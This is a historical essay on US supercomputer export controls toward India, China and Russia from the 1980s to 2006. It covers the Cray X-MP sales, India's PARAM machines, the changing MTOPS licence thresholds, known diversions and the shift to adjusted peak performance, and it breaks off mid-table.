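On 12 November 1987 Krishna Kaul, a member of the upper house, asked whether American reluctance had forced India to buy the X-MP/14, and why the government had accepted a computer of "inferior quality". K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, replied that the X-MP/14 met India's needs. According to the Rajya Sabha's *Written Answers to Questions* (1987), he said that it had "exactly the same technology" as the X-MP/24 and identical processors, and that only its capacity was lower.

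Singh was defending a purchase that critics at home called second-rate, so he had reason to play down the difference between the two models. Datapro's specifications mostly support him, since both models had the same clock speed, word length and memory. He overstated the case in one respect, because India probably did not get the circuits that Datapro lists as a feature of X-MPs with more than one processor, which let the processors exchange data and coordinate their work.

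Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, but reducing the number of processors did little to protect the design. A Soviet engineer who examined an X-MP/14 could have studied the same processor as in an X-MP/24, and would have missed only the means of connecting two of them. Protecting the design therefore depended on keeping Soviet engineers away from the machine.

Singh also said that the two governments would consult regularly, so that American supercomputer exports to India would reflect technical progress and India's "increasing capability". The Indian government thus expected the limit to rise. A higher limit would also be easier to act on, because Cray had announced early in 1987 that owners of an X-MP/14, the model the United States would sell to India, could have it upgraded on site to an X-MP/24, which the United States would not sell to India. Cray began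 to build both models in the same size of cabinet to make the upgrade possible.

### What half the speed denied a weapons designer

A weapons designer can usually wait longer than a forecaster. A simulation that took ten days on an X-MP/24, using both processors as efficiently as NCAR's climate model did, would have taken about nineteen and a half days on an X-MP/14. The two computers had the same memory, so the X-MP/14 could have run the simulation in the same detail and produced the same answer.

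The delay adds up over a whole programme. At NCAR each processor delivered about 500 hours of computing a month. At that rate, a design team that needed 200 simulations of 30 processor-hours each, or 6,000 hours in all, would have finished in a year with an X-MP/14 to itself and in six months with an X-MP/24. The six-month delay matters, but it is short for a weapons programme that lasts many years.

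The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb*, which argues against such exports, accepts that a country can build its first atomic bomb without a supercomputer. A supercomputer helps later, with making warheads more efficient, developing missiles, and reducing the need for physical tests. The paper cites an Energy Department estimate that the high-explosive part of a 1955 weapon took about 180 tests to design, and that computing had since cut the number to fewer than five. If a supercomputer can replace that many tests, one that runs at half the speed can replace most of them too. The argument is therefore a reason to refuse both Crays or to guard either one closely, but it gives little support for approving the X-MP/14 while refusing the X-MP/24.

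A House of Representatives Select Committee reached a similar view in a 1999 report on China. It judged that high-performance computers were not necessary for designing nuclear warheads, although China could use them for that purpose.

The best argument for withholding the second processor is that it would have left much less time for weapons programs, which at a busy weather centre would have had to use the time left over after the forecasts. If the centre ran one ten-day forecast every day at the speeds estimated above, an X-MP/14 would use about 290 of the 500 processor-hours available each month, leaving 210. An X-MP/24 would use 300 of 1,000 hours, leaving 700. Withholding one processor would thus remove about 70 per cent of the spare time. It is unclear whether American officials reasoned this way. The benefit would also have been smaller in the first five years, before the centre had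 its full forecasting system.

### Guards at the weather centre

On-site controls can allow a weather forecast and stop a weapons simulation, which a limit on speed cannot do. Martin and Raghuram write that the United States barred use of the Cray for space and nuclear research and kept the machine under "direct US security till 1994".

This sounds stricter than the tentative agreement of December 1986, in which the United States had reportedly dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. Both accounts could be right if Americans watched over the site while Indians ran the computer, or if the final agreement of October 1987 restored some of the earlier demands. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

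Some evidence suggests that the restrictions worked. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that scientists had been turned away from the weather centre when they came to run "urgent calculations" for light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. Indian articles at the time complained of "American highhandedness". The restrictions applied even to work that the United States supported. In August 1988 India's defence minister had told parliament that the two countries were already cooperating on technology for the Light Combat Aircraft.

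Auerbach got the story from Cray officials, who were using it to defend the sale of a second computer to India and so had a commercial interest in showing that safeguards worked. The engineers had also stated their purpose openly, which made them easy to refuse. A weapons programme that wanted to cheat would have sent someone with a program disguised as weather research, and the 1992 incident is not evidence of whether the staff would have noticed. Still, the safeguards kept missile engineers off the machine at least once, while the change of model would only have made them wait longer for their results.

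The ban also gave India's weapons and defence researchers a reason to build their own computers, over which American guards had no authority. According to Martin and Raghuram, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research group did so because they could not use the Cray.

The X-MP/14 stayed in use for several years after the guards left. *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal* (Ahmed, 1997) reports that Cray was still maintaining it under the agreement between the two governments, for 25 million rupees a year. The company said a replacement would cost slightly less than two years of maintenance. The forecasters were still using the machine in June 1998, when *Met Office Set To Go Hi-Tech* (Ahmed, 1998) called it a "vintage" Cray. In 2001 the centre acquired a new Cray rated at 28.8 billion operations per second, about 120 times the peak speed of the X-MP/14.

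In his 1997 article, Ahmed calls the old machine an XMP-216, which in Cray's numbering means two processors and 16 million words of memory. The centre's own history does not mention an upgrade, so he may have been mistaken. If he was right, some time after 1989 the United States let India have the second processor it had refused in 1987, with four times as much memory.

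## India's second Cray and the PARAM computer

About six weeks after Gandhi dedicated the weather centre's X-MP/14, the Indian government was planning to buy another like it. A minister told the Rajya Sabha in a written answer of 9 May, *Instation of Cray X-MP/14 Super Computers in States* (1989), that it would go to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. This was a harder case for the United States than the weather centre, because a research institute runs programs in many fields, and some of the work at Bangalore concerned rockets.

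Gary Milhollin, a law professor and director of the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, attacked the sale in The Washington Post (1990) while the licence application was pending. He wrote that the institute studied stresses on rocket bodies and supersonic combustion. India's first intermediate-range missile, launched in 1989, had a solid-fuel first stage from the space programme, so civilian rocket research could directly improve missiles. He also doubted that inspectors could police such work. He noted, in discussing a similar sale to a Brazilian aircraft maker, that the calculations for airflow around an aircraft and a missile are basically the same.

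According to Milhollin, the Commerce and State Departments were pushing for the sales. The Pentagon had vetoed all of them under Reagan but now supported them. Only the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, with help from the Energy Department, still opposed them.

### Two years of argument over safeguards

On 13 December 1990 the White House (1990) announced that President Bush had ruled on a group of long-pending applications to export computers to Brazil, India and China. He approved several, on condition of "stringent safeguards" to restrict the computers to peaceful civilian uses. The statement did not identify the machines, but Auerbach (1993), in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*, describes a two-year dispute over safeguards that ended in December 1992, when India gave up on the purchase. The dates suggest that the United States approved the Bangalore sale in principle and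 then could not agree with India on the conditions.

The dispute resembled the one over the weather centre's machine. According to Halan's *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers* (1993), the United States wanted Cray representatives stationed at the institute to make sure nobody used the computer for weapons work, and India balked.

Later accounts give other dates and causes. Johnston puts the collapse in 1993, after four years of review, although he dates the licence request to 1990. In a 1998 newspaper report, *Us Security Clampdown A Virus For Computer Majors*, Ahmed and Mazumdar blame a ceiling of 900 MTOPS that the United States imposed in 1991. That year the United States defined supercomputers as starting at 195 MTOPS, and neither of the March 1993 reports mentions a ceiling. December 1992 is the more reliable date for the deal's failure because Auerbach was writing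 three months later.

Cray had already built the $10 million computer, serial number 1205. In March 1993 it stood in the company's Wisconsin factory with its outer panels off, and engineers were using it to test spare parts. Its technology was 11 years old, and a buyer could get a newer low-end Cray for the same price.

Halan identifies the machine as an X-MP. It probably had one processor, since the Indian government had planned for something comparable to an X-MP/14. Auerbach's report that the latest Indian computer was 28 times more powerful than the X-MP also suggests this. Halan gives the newer computer a peak of 6,000 megaflops, which implies about 214 megaflops for the X-MP, close to the 235 estimated earlier for one X-MP processor.

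### The Indian programme

India had started work on its own supercomputer before it tried to buy a second Cray. Patnaik's *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East* dates the decision to 1987 and gives the main motives as the delays in getting the weather centre's Cray and a belief that Indian engineers could build a supercomputer themselves. In August 1988 the government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), with three years and 375 million rupees to deliver a machine with a peak speed of 1,000 megaflops.

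In August 1990, C-DAC showed Indian companies a 64-processor prototype rated at 270 megaflops, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Indigenous Super-Computer* (1990). A government review in June 1991 found that C-DAC had largely met its schedule but had fallen short in testing and integration, as a minister told the lower house of parliament, the Lok Sabha (1993). Patnaik says that C-DAC delivered the full 256-processor machine in August 1991. It was called PARAM, which means "supreme" in Sanskrit and also stands for "parallel machine".

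The PARAM project cost more than a Cray. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reports that it took 370 million rupees and 300 person-years of work, when an advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. But the money also paid for a design that C-DAC could sell and an institution that had 200 scientists and engineers by the end of 1992.

### How PARAM differed from a Cray

An X-MP/14 had one very fast processor with a single large memory, while PARAM had up to 256 slow processors, each with its own memory. PARAM's processors were transputers, chips that the British firm Inmos designed to be linked together. Each had a peak speed of 4.25 megaflops, about 1/55 that of the Cray processor. C-DAC developed the rest of the machine and more than a million lines of software. As Patnaik puts it, "only the chips were imported".

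The difference matters most to the programmer. On the Cray, a weather model can keep its whole map in one memory. On PARAM, the programmer has to cut the map into, say, 256 blocks and give one to each processor. Each processor can calculate the weather inside its own block, but at the edges it needs figures from neighbouring processors, which send them as messages after every time step. Processors may sit idle while the messages travel. C-DAC therefore had to train more than 200 scientists to use PARAM and help them rewrite their programs.

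In the Lok Sabha's *Super Computer Params* (1991), a minister gave the official peak speed as 1,000 megaflops. This is roughly the sum of the individual peaks of 256 processors, which at 4.25 megaflops each comes to 1,088. The prototype's 270 megaflops came from the same kind of sum, with 64 processors totaling 272.

According to Patnaik, the full machine sustained 100 to 200 megaflops on real programs, which is 10 to 20 per cent of its peak. That is two to four times the 56 megaflops estimated earlier as an X-MP/14's average. But the comparison overstates PARAM's advantage, because the Cray estimate comes from everything a busy research centre ran, while the PARAM figure comes from applications that programmers had adapted to it.

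PARAM's design was weak on programs that did not divide well among processors. In NCAR's climate model, about 2.7 per cent of the work could not be shared. If the model takes 100 hours on one transputer, then on PARAM's 256 the unshared part still takes 2.7 hours and the rest takes 97.3 divided by 256, or about 0.4 hours, for a total of 3.1. PARAM is then only about 32 times as fast as one transputer, equivalent to a single processor with a peak of about 138 megaflops. The X-MP/14 had a peak of 235 megaflops. If both kinds of processor reached the same share of their peak, the Cray would finish this job first, even though PARAM's official peak was four times higher.

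Indian engineers tried to run the weather centre's forecasting program on PARAM, and they disagree about the result. Lokesh Bhasin, who worked on the project, told Martin and Raghuram that PARAM "did not give exact results" and that its performance was unstable. V. P. Bhatkar, the head of C-DAC, replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. Both had an interest in the answer, because Bhatkar's organisation had built PARAM and Bhasin had left it for Silicon Graphics, which by then owned Cray.

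C-DAC soon judged the transputer too weak. In 1992 and 1993 it built the PARAM 8600 around Intel's i860, an American processor with a claimed peak of 60 megaflops. Sixteen i860s sustained 100 to 200 megaflops, about as much as the original 256 transputers. The improvement came largely from a better imported chip, so the Indian computer now depended on an American component.

### A "horror story" or a vindication

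American business and anti-proliferation campaigners drew opposite lessons from the failed Bangalore sale. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce told Auerbach that the episode was a "horror story", bad for both American commerce and non-proliferation. Lisa Kjaer of Cray said that the US government had "essentially created competition" for American computer makers. Auerbach added that India could use its own machines in its nuclear programme without restriction and sell them to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya.

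Milhollin thought the fact that India had to develop its own supercomputer "vindicates our policy". He said that a man's ability to make a pistol is no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Others on his side, whose case Johnston summarises, argued that the delay had held back India's secret work on nuclear weapons. They added that American firms had not lost the market to a foreign competitor, because India would not have had to build its own computer if one had been offering an equivalent.

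Kjaer and Milhollin disagreed about whether the outcome was good, but both assumed that American policy had driven India to build a supercomputer. The same argument, that denying exports leads countries to develop their own substitutes, has returned in the debate over selling AI chips to China.

The failure of the Bangalore sale cannot have caused PARAM. C-DAC was nine months old when the minister announced the plan to buy the machine, and it delivered PARAM sixteen months before India withdrew. PARAM may have contributed to the sale's failure, since a government with its own supercomputer had less reason to accept American staff at one of its institutes.

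The earlier delays over the weather centre's Cray are a better candidate, and Patnaik names them as a motive. But India went ahead with C-DAC even though the United States had agreed to sell it that Cray. Not every Indian project began in response to export controls. The National Aerospace Laboratory in Bangalore started its own parallel computer, Flosolver, in 1986 because, according to Patnaik, its existing computer was too slow and laboratories abroad were building similar machines. Export controls probably added money and urgency to work that some Indian engineers would have done anyway.

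### How far PARAM replaced American machines

PARAM sold in small numbers. Auerbach counted 14 buyers by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia. The Russian buyers liked the price of $350,000. By 1996 C-DAC had sold 32 machines, only two of them the new PARAM 9000, according to Business Standard. Ahmed and Mazumdar report that in early 1998 India had more than 500 high-end systems from Silicon Graphics, IBM and Digital. That figure includes workstations, so comparing it with PARAM's sales overstates the gap, but PARAM had clearly not driven American companies out of the Indian market.

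GAO reported that in 1998 Energy Department officials believed PARAM computers rated about 2,000 MTOPS but could not get access to one to test it. By then C-DAC had sold Indian scientific institutions five machines with a peak of 2 gigaflops, or 2,000 megaflops, which supports the estimate, although megaflops and MTOPS are different units. The design allowed for faster machines, and Netlib, an online library for scientific computing, lists a PARAM 9000 with up to 200 processors and a theoretical peak of 12 gigaflops. No American threshold could stop C-DAC from building a machine of that size if it could get the processors.

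PARAM was not the computer that mattered most for weapons. A C-DAC official said in Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* that no defence organisation in India used it, and that some of them had projects of their own. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, India's leading nuclear laboratory, had a real shortage of computing. Until 1992 its scientists used old Norwegian computers that took hours to solve problems of moderate size. That year the laboratory assembled a parallel machine, Anupam, from standard circuit boards carrying Intel's i860 processor. With 24 processors, it reached more than 160 megaflops on a program that calculates airflow around an aircraft.

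American controls may therefore have slowed the laboratory's calculations until 1992. After that, keeping X-MP-class computers out of India gave much less protection, because engineers could build one of similar speed from parts on the open market. The claim that the delay held back Indian nuclear weapons is harder to test. Johnston cites no weapon that India finished later because it lacked a Cray, and any evidence of one would probably be secret.

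The Bangalore institute soon got American computers. In 1994 IBM installed one that performed 1.4 billion operations per second, about six times the peak of a one-processor X-MP, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). Digital supplied another in 1996. The Commerce Department licensed both sales. In 1997 IBM upgraded its machine twice, to 5.8 billion operations per second, apparently without the licence it needed, and the Customs Service opened an investigation. GAO counted 19 American high-performance computers that went to India without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, after the government had raised its thresholds.

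These sales weaken both sides' accounts. Cray lost $10 million, but American industry kept its Indian customers. Milhollin's policy kept an X-MP out of a missile research centre for a few years, but the centre then bought a much faster computer.

India's own supercomputers did not fully replace imported ones. Martin and Raghuram found that the Bhabha centre was planning to buy a Cray despite having built Anupam. H. K. Kaura, who ran its computer division, said the centre needed one for high-speed jobs that its own machines could not run without modification. Bhatkar suspected that the United States had relaxed its controls to keep an Indian supercomputer industry from developing. C. K. Raju, who had worked at C-DAC, feared that laboratories with a Cray would neglect their own designs, and that the United States would then refuse to sell them the next model.

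## The thresholds of 1991 to 2006 and the computers that outgrew them

While Indian laboratories were assembling their own parallel machines, the United States kept raising the speed above which a computer needed an export licence. GAO counted seven revisions between 1993 and January 2002. The revisions kept pace with ordinary computers, but GAO repeatedly found that the government had not worked out how a buyer could use the extra speed for military purposes.

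### How a computer got its MTOPS rating

An exporter started with the number of arithmetic operations a processor could perform each second, in millions. The exporter then multiplied this by a factor for the length of the numbers, since an operation on long numbers does more work than one on short numbers:

MTOPS = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + bits/96)

For 64-bit numbers the factor is 1. For 32-bit numbers it is two thirds.

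Intel's Pentium II, a common personal computer chip in 1998, ran at 350 million cycles per second and could complete one floating-point operation per cycle. Its arithmetic unit worked with 80-bit numbers, so the factor was 1/3 + 80/96, or 1.167. Multiplying 350 by this factor gives 408.33 MTOPS, the rating GAO reports for the chip.

When several processors shared a memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 75 per cent. A computer with two of these chips was therefore rated at 408 plus 306, or about 715 MTOPS, instead of 817. The discount allowed for the time processors lose waiting for one another. Processors with separate memories could count for less, depending on the speed of the links between them.

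An exporter selling an upgrade had to count the performance of the whole enlarged system. In an example in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, a buyer owns a system of 69,000 MTOPS and wants to add 140,000, so the exporter has to apply for a licence for 209,000.

Under MTOPS, computers linked by an ordinary network such as Ethernet were rated separately, so a hundred linked computers had the same rating as one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) describes separate rating as the established practice.

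### The thresholds and their dates

The government used MTOPS both to define a supercomputer and to decide which sales to particular countries needed a licence. This table separates the two uses. The last column applied to China and Russia from 1994 and also to India from 1996.

| Announced | In force | Definition of a supercomputer (MTOPS) | Licence threshold for civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
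| June 1991 | May 1992 | 195 | |
| Autumn 1993 | February 1994 | 1,500 (announced as 2,000) | |
| April 1994 | April 1994 | | 1,000 |
| October 1995 | January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | February 2000 | | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | August 2000 | | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | August 2000 | | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | January 2001 | | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | March 2002 | | 190,000 |

Sources differ on several of these dates, mostly because some give the date a rule was announced and others the date it took effect. The House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999) gives 1988 as the date of the 195 MTOPS definition, which the United States had agreed with Japan. But Congress defined supercomputers in megaflops in 1988, and according to the Bureau of Industry and Security the government rated exports in MTOPS only from August 1991. The committee probably converted an older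 limit into the newer unit.

There are also two explanations for the drop from 2,000 to 1,500. Johnston credits lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, while McLoughlin and Fergusson cite Japan's objection. Both may have contributed, but the House committee's account supports the second. In February 1994 the United States announced that it had agreed with Japan on 1,500 and would keep seeking Japan's consent to 2,000.

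The 1996 rule sorted countries into four tiers based on their weapons programmes, membership in non-proliferation agreements, own export controls, relations with the United States, licensing history and any United Nations sanctions against them.

| Tier | Examples | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | Never |
| 2 (106 countries) | Latin America, South Korea, South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
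| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, from 2,000 for military buyers |
| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Virtual embargo |

In the third tier, a computer rated at 4,000 MTOPS needed a licence to go to a Chinese weapons laboratory but not to a Chinese university. The July 1999 changes raised the threshold for military buyers to 6,500 MTOPS, and in August 2000 the government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers and applied a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS to everyone in the tier.

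### How fast the thresholds rose

The nearly thousandfold increase that GAO describes from 1993 to 2002 is the ratio of two different kinds of threshold. The 1993 figure, 195, defined a supercomputer, and the 2002 figure, 190,000, was the licence threshold for third-tier countries.

The threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier is a consistent series. It rose 27-fold, from 7,000 in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002, doubling about every 15 months.

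Desktop computers improved at a similar rate. The Pentium II of 1998 was rated at 408 MTOPS and most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000, a doubling every 15 to 19 months. The civilian threshold was about 17 times the Pentium II's rating in 1998 and 16 to 32 times that of a new desktop in 2004. Under the 1996 thresholds, many 2004 desktops would have needed a licence for any buyer in China, and all of them would have needed one for a Chinese military buyer.

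The result was close to the moving index that the National Academies had proposed in 1991, except that officials changed the number by hand. It had the same weakness, since it would eventually lift the license requirement on computers fast enough for military work. The House committee printed a count of 192 computer applications at the US Defense Department, sorted by the speed at which the department ran them. Of these, 85 ran below 7,000 MTOPS, 123 below 20,000 and 170 below 30,000. Raising the civilian threshold from 7,000 to 20,000 therefore put 38 more of these applications within reach of computers that could be exported without a license. The count gives every application equal weight, and it is based on the work of American researchers, which may not be what Chinese or Indian researchers needed to do.

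Officials also tried to anticipate the market. At a hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), Harold Johnson of GAO testified that the government had relied on manufacturers' expected chip sales rather than actual sales. The levels announced in July 1999 roughly matched the performance of computers with four and eight Intel processors that were due a year later.

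The increase to 190,000 MTOPS was further ahead of the market. The President's report to Congress said that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies the report named and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. Some of the others had no plans to make one because they saw no software or market for it. McLoughlin and Fergusson give a single Itanium a rating of 6,500 MTOPS. Under the 75 per cent rule, 32 of them would reach about 158,000, so the 190,000 figure was probably based on a faster version of the chip.

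An industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, had requested the increase. The Commerce Department did not formally study foreign availability because, its officials said, the industry had made its case informally. The State Department accepted that the President's justification had shortcomings but defended the decision, arguing that buyers could link smaller computers together anyway.

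### Fewer licences and more exports

The 1996 relaxation quickly reduced licensing. GAO reports that applications fell from 459 in fiscal 1995 to 125 in fiscal 1997, and approved licences from 395 to 42. Over the same period, exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 to 3,330 a year. The real increase was probably larger, since only the earlier figure includes machines between 1,500 and 2,000 MTOPS. GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change. Nearly three quarters of the computers exported after the relaxation went to first-tier countries, mainly American allies.

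Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies shipped 77 machines to China and 19 to India without individual licences. The 77 had a combined rating of about 239,000 MTOPS. From March 2002, a Chinese buyer could import a single computer with about four-fifths of that rating without a licence. According to the House committee, China may have received as many as 603 machines by late 1998. That figure includes 434 that exporters had told the government they intended to ship, and some of those may never have been shipped.

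Under the 1996 rule, exporters had to judge for themselves whether a buyer in the third tier was civilian or military. This was hardest in China, where many state-owned companies had close ties to the army. Some officials and company representatives told GAO that exporters lacked the information to tell the difference. Enforcement also became harder, because the Commerce Department now had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, about a military user. Before 1996, an unlicensed shipment to almost any country was itself a violation.

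### The computers at Arzamas-16, Chelyabinsk-70 and Changsha

The Soviet Union designed its hydrogen bomb at Arzamas-16, a laboratory in the town now called Sarov. American officials had refused applications from IBM and Hewlett-Packard to sell computers to Russia's atomic energy ministry, which ran the weapons laboratories. IBM computers reached Arzamas-16 anyway, 17 of them by GAO's count and 16 by McLoughlin and Fergusson's.

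On 31 July 1998 an IBM subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine, $8.5 million. The United States first demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiation, it settled for a Russian promise to move them from the laboratory to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in the same town in October 1999.

A second Russian weapons laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, obtained computers from Silicon Graphics. The American government learned of the sale in February 1997, when Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, publicly boasted about it. According to Johnston, press reports rated the machines at about 4,500 MTOPS, a level that required a licence for sale to a military buyer but not to a civilian one. The head of Silicon Graphics said the Russians had told the company that the computers were for environmental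 science. Critics pointed out that a Commerce Department directory listed the buyer as a nuclear weapons design centre, and that the laboratory's website described its work on nuclear explosives.

In the Chinese case, Automated Systems, a Hong Kong reseller, sold a Sun Microsystems computer to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on 26 December 1996. Before delivery, somebody resold it to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology, which received it in March 1997. Automated Systems told Sun that the new owner was an educational institute, but McLoughlin and Fergusson describe it as a weapons research centre run by the Chinese army.

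Frank Deliberti, an American export enforcement official, asked the embassy in Beijing about the institute and told Sun what he learned. Sun then tried to get the computer back. According to the House Select Committee, China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties, and later said that the institute did not exist, that the paperwork was fictitious and that the real buyer was a company called Yuanwang, reportedly part of China's defence technology commission. The ministry refused to help recover the computer, but the computer returned to the United States on 6 November 1997.

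In all three cases the computers were fast enough that selling them to a weapons laboratory required a licence, and the rule failed because the seller ignored or did not know who the buyer was. A lower civilian threshold would have made the companies apply for a licence whoever the buyer was, and officials could have checked the buyer's identity. But officials would also have had to review many more sales to ordinary businesses.

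### Notices before export and inspections afterwards

Congress responded in November 1997 with the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 1998. Johnston explains the act as a reaction to the news about Russia and China, which fits the dates. McLoughlin and Fergusson call it partly a response to the House Select Committee, but the House did not create that committee until 1998.

The act made exporters notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy, State or the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. The President could raise the notification level, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting six months. Commerce also had to inspect every such computer after delivery.

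The notices let the government use intelligence that companies did not have. However, a Defense Department study in November 1998 found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. The study also described how a buyer could get round the rule by importing a computer below the licence threshold and later adding processors that were each below 2,000 MTOPS, without further notice to anyone. The notices ended for the third tier in March 2001.

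Inspections depended on the consent of the other government. Britain, France and Germany carried out the checks themselves rather than allow American inspectors. China refused all checks until June 1998, when it agreed to terms that the House committee called "wholly inadequate". It treated American requests as non-binding, had its own ministry do the inspecting and allowed no checks once a computer had been in the country for six months. By November 1998, officials had completed one check in China under the agreement. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified to a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be controlled.

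Inspectors learned little about how the owner used the computer, even from a successful visit. A computer sometimes used to simulate warheads looks the same during a visit as one that only processes bank records. Inspectors would have had to examine the programs and internal records, and Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that an owner could easily conceal the real use. A thorough examination was possible but costly and intrusive. It also required experts, and the officials making the visits had no special training in computers. Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed usage logs, had made no short-notice visits and left exporters to monitor licence conditions.

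The visits could still expose a diversion like the one to Changsha by confirming a computer's location. Confirming the location would not have helped at India's weather centre, where the worry was about who might run programs on the Cray.

GAO's finding that agencies had no evidence of secret upgrades is weak evidence that nobody made any, because inspectors visited few computers in China and could see little. A buyer who could link several computers also had less reason to risk a secret upgrade.

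### The Cox committee's findings

The House Select Committee, chaired by Christopher Cox, investigated transfers of American technology to China and published its report in May 1999. In its summary, the committee says that China "has been using" high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work. Later in the chapter it says only that China is "almost certain to use" American ones, and concedes that the specific military uses are difficult to determine. The committee inferred the use mainly from China's needs and its access to the machines. It did not describe a weapons calculation on any particular computer.

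The argument about China's needs was a serious one. China had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, so its designers would have to rely more on simulation to maintain old warheads or change their designs. The committee printed estimates of the computing this would take:

| Test data available | First, simple weapon | Advanced or ageing weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 200 to 400 MTOPS | 400 to 10,000 MTOPS |
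| Some data | 400 to 1,000 MTOPS | 4,000 to 1,000,000 MTOPS |
| No data | 400 to 4,000 MTOPS | More than 1,000,000 MTOPS |

These ranges are too wide to justify a particular threshold. A Chinese designer with full test data for an advanced weapon might manage with a 1998 desktop or need a machine well above the licence threshold of the time. With no data, the designer would need a computer more than 75 times as fast as any the United States had licensed for China. The committee believed that China had stolen American weapon designs and judged that stolen test data would greatly reduce the computing power required.

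The committee also found a gap inside the American weapons laboratories. Letting a foreign citizen use a controlled computer could legally count as an export, but Commerce officials could not recall the laboratories ever applying for a licence. The laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS either. The 1985 dispute over foreign users of American supercomputers had evidently not produced a working procedure.

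The committee recommended annual assessments of the threat from computer exports to China, tests of computers that buyers might link together, and lower thresholds for China if it would not accept proper inspections. Two months after the report, the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the thresholds.

### Clusters and loose parts

By 1999 the established way to exceed a threshold without a licence was to build a cluster. According to the House committee, this required a network switch for about $2,000, interface cards for about $1,500, cables for about $100, and standard software. For a large system, the network added about 10 per cent to the cost of the computers. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory said that any country could have as much computing power as it could afford, up to about 50,000 MTOPS.

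In December 2000, GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. The licence threshold for China, Russia and India was then 28,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department had put one Indian facility on a list of buyers that might divert goods to weapons programmes, yet the facility was advertising a system of linked workstations. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines were ineffective.

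Comparing 70,000 with 28,000 exaggerates the point, because a cluster's combined rating overstates its useful speed. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, estimated in 1995 that a cluster of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS could do the work of a single computer of 20,000, but only on some problems and after six months to a year of effort. At that ratio, a 70,000 MTOPS cluster is equivalent to a single computer of 17,500 to 35,000, which is roughly where the threshold stood. Los Alamos officials said clusters were harder to run than to build, since users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software did automatically. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a stand-alone high-performance computer.

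A buyer could also avoid the threshold by importing a computer in pieces. Johnson told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that American companies could ship processors of up to 3,500 MTOPS without a licence to civilian users in China and Russia, along with most of the parts needed to combine four or eight of them. Under the 75 per cent rule, eight such processors sharing a memory have a rating of about 21,900 MTOPS. A complete computer with that rating would have needed a licence in May 2000.

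Commerce and GAO drew different conclusions from this. In 1998 Commerce argued that computers below the thresholds were so common that nobody could control them, and it dismissed foreign availability as a Cold War concept. GAO replied that American companies dominated the world market, that their Japanese and German competitors faced similar controls, and that third-tier countries could not easily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. GAO's case was strong for complete machines in 1998 but weaker for clusters, because their components were ordinary products the United States had already sold by the million.

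### From MTOPS to adjusted peak performance

GAO's 2000 report called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing. Engineers had designed the metric around 1990 for simpler processors. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the metric greatly overrated computers built from ordinary processors compared with true vector supercomputers. Calculating it had also become so complicated that an exporter sometimes needed a manufacturer's confidential design details, and experts could still disagree about the rating.

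In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a replacement, adjusted peak performance (APP), and the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement accepted it unanimously. The United States adopted it on 24 April 2006. To calculate it, an exporter takes each processor's peak number of 64-bit floating-point operations per second, in trillions, and multiplies it by a weight. The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The sum is the computer's rating in "weighted teraflops":

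APP = sum of (weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second)

The weights reflect how much of its peak speed each type of machine tends to achieve on real programs. A processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has a rating of zero.

The bureau's guide gives the example of an AMD Opteron, a common server chip. The chip runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, for a peak of 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. The following table compares larger machines. The Cray XT3 uses the same Opteron processors, while the Cray X1E uses vector processors.

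| Computer | Processors | Total peak (teraflops) | APP (weighted teraflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Opteron server | 4 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
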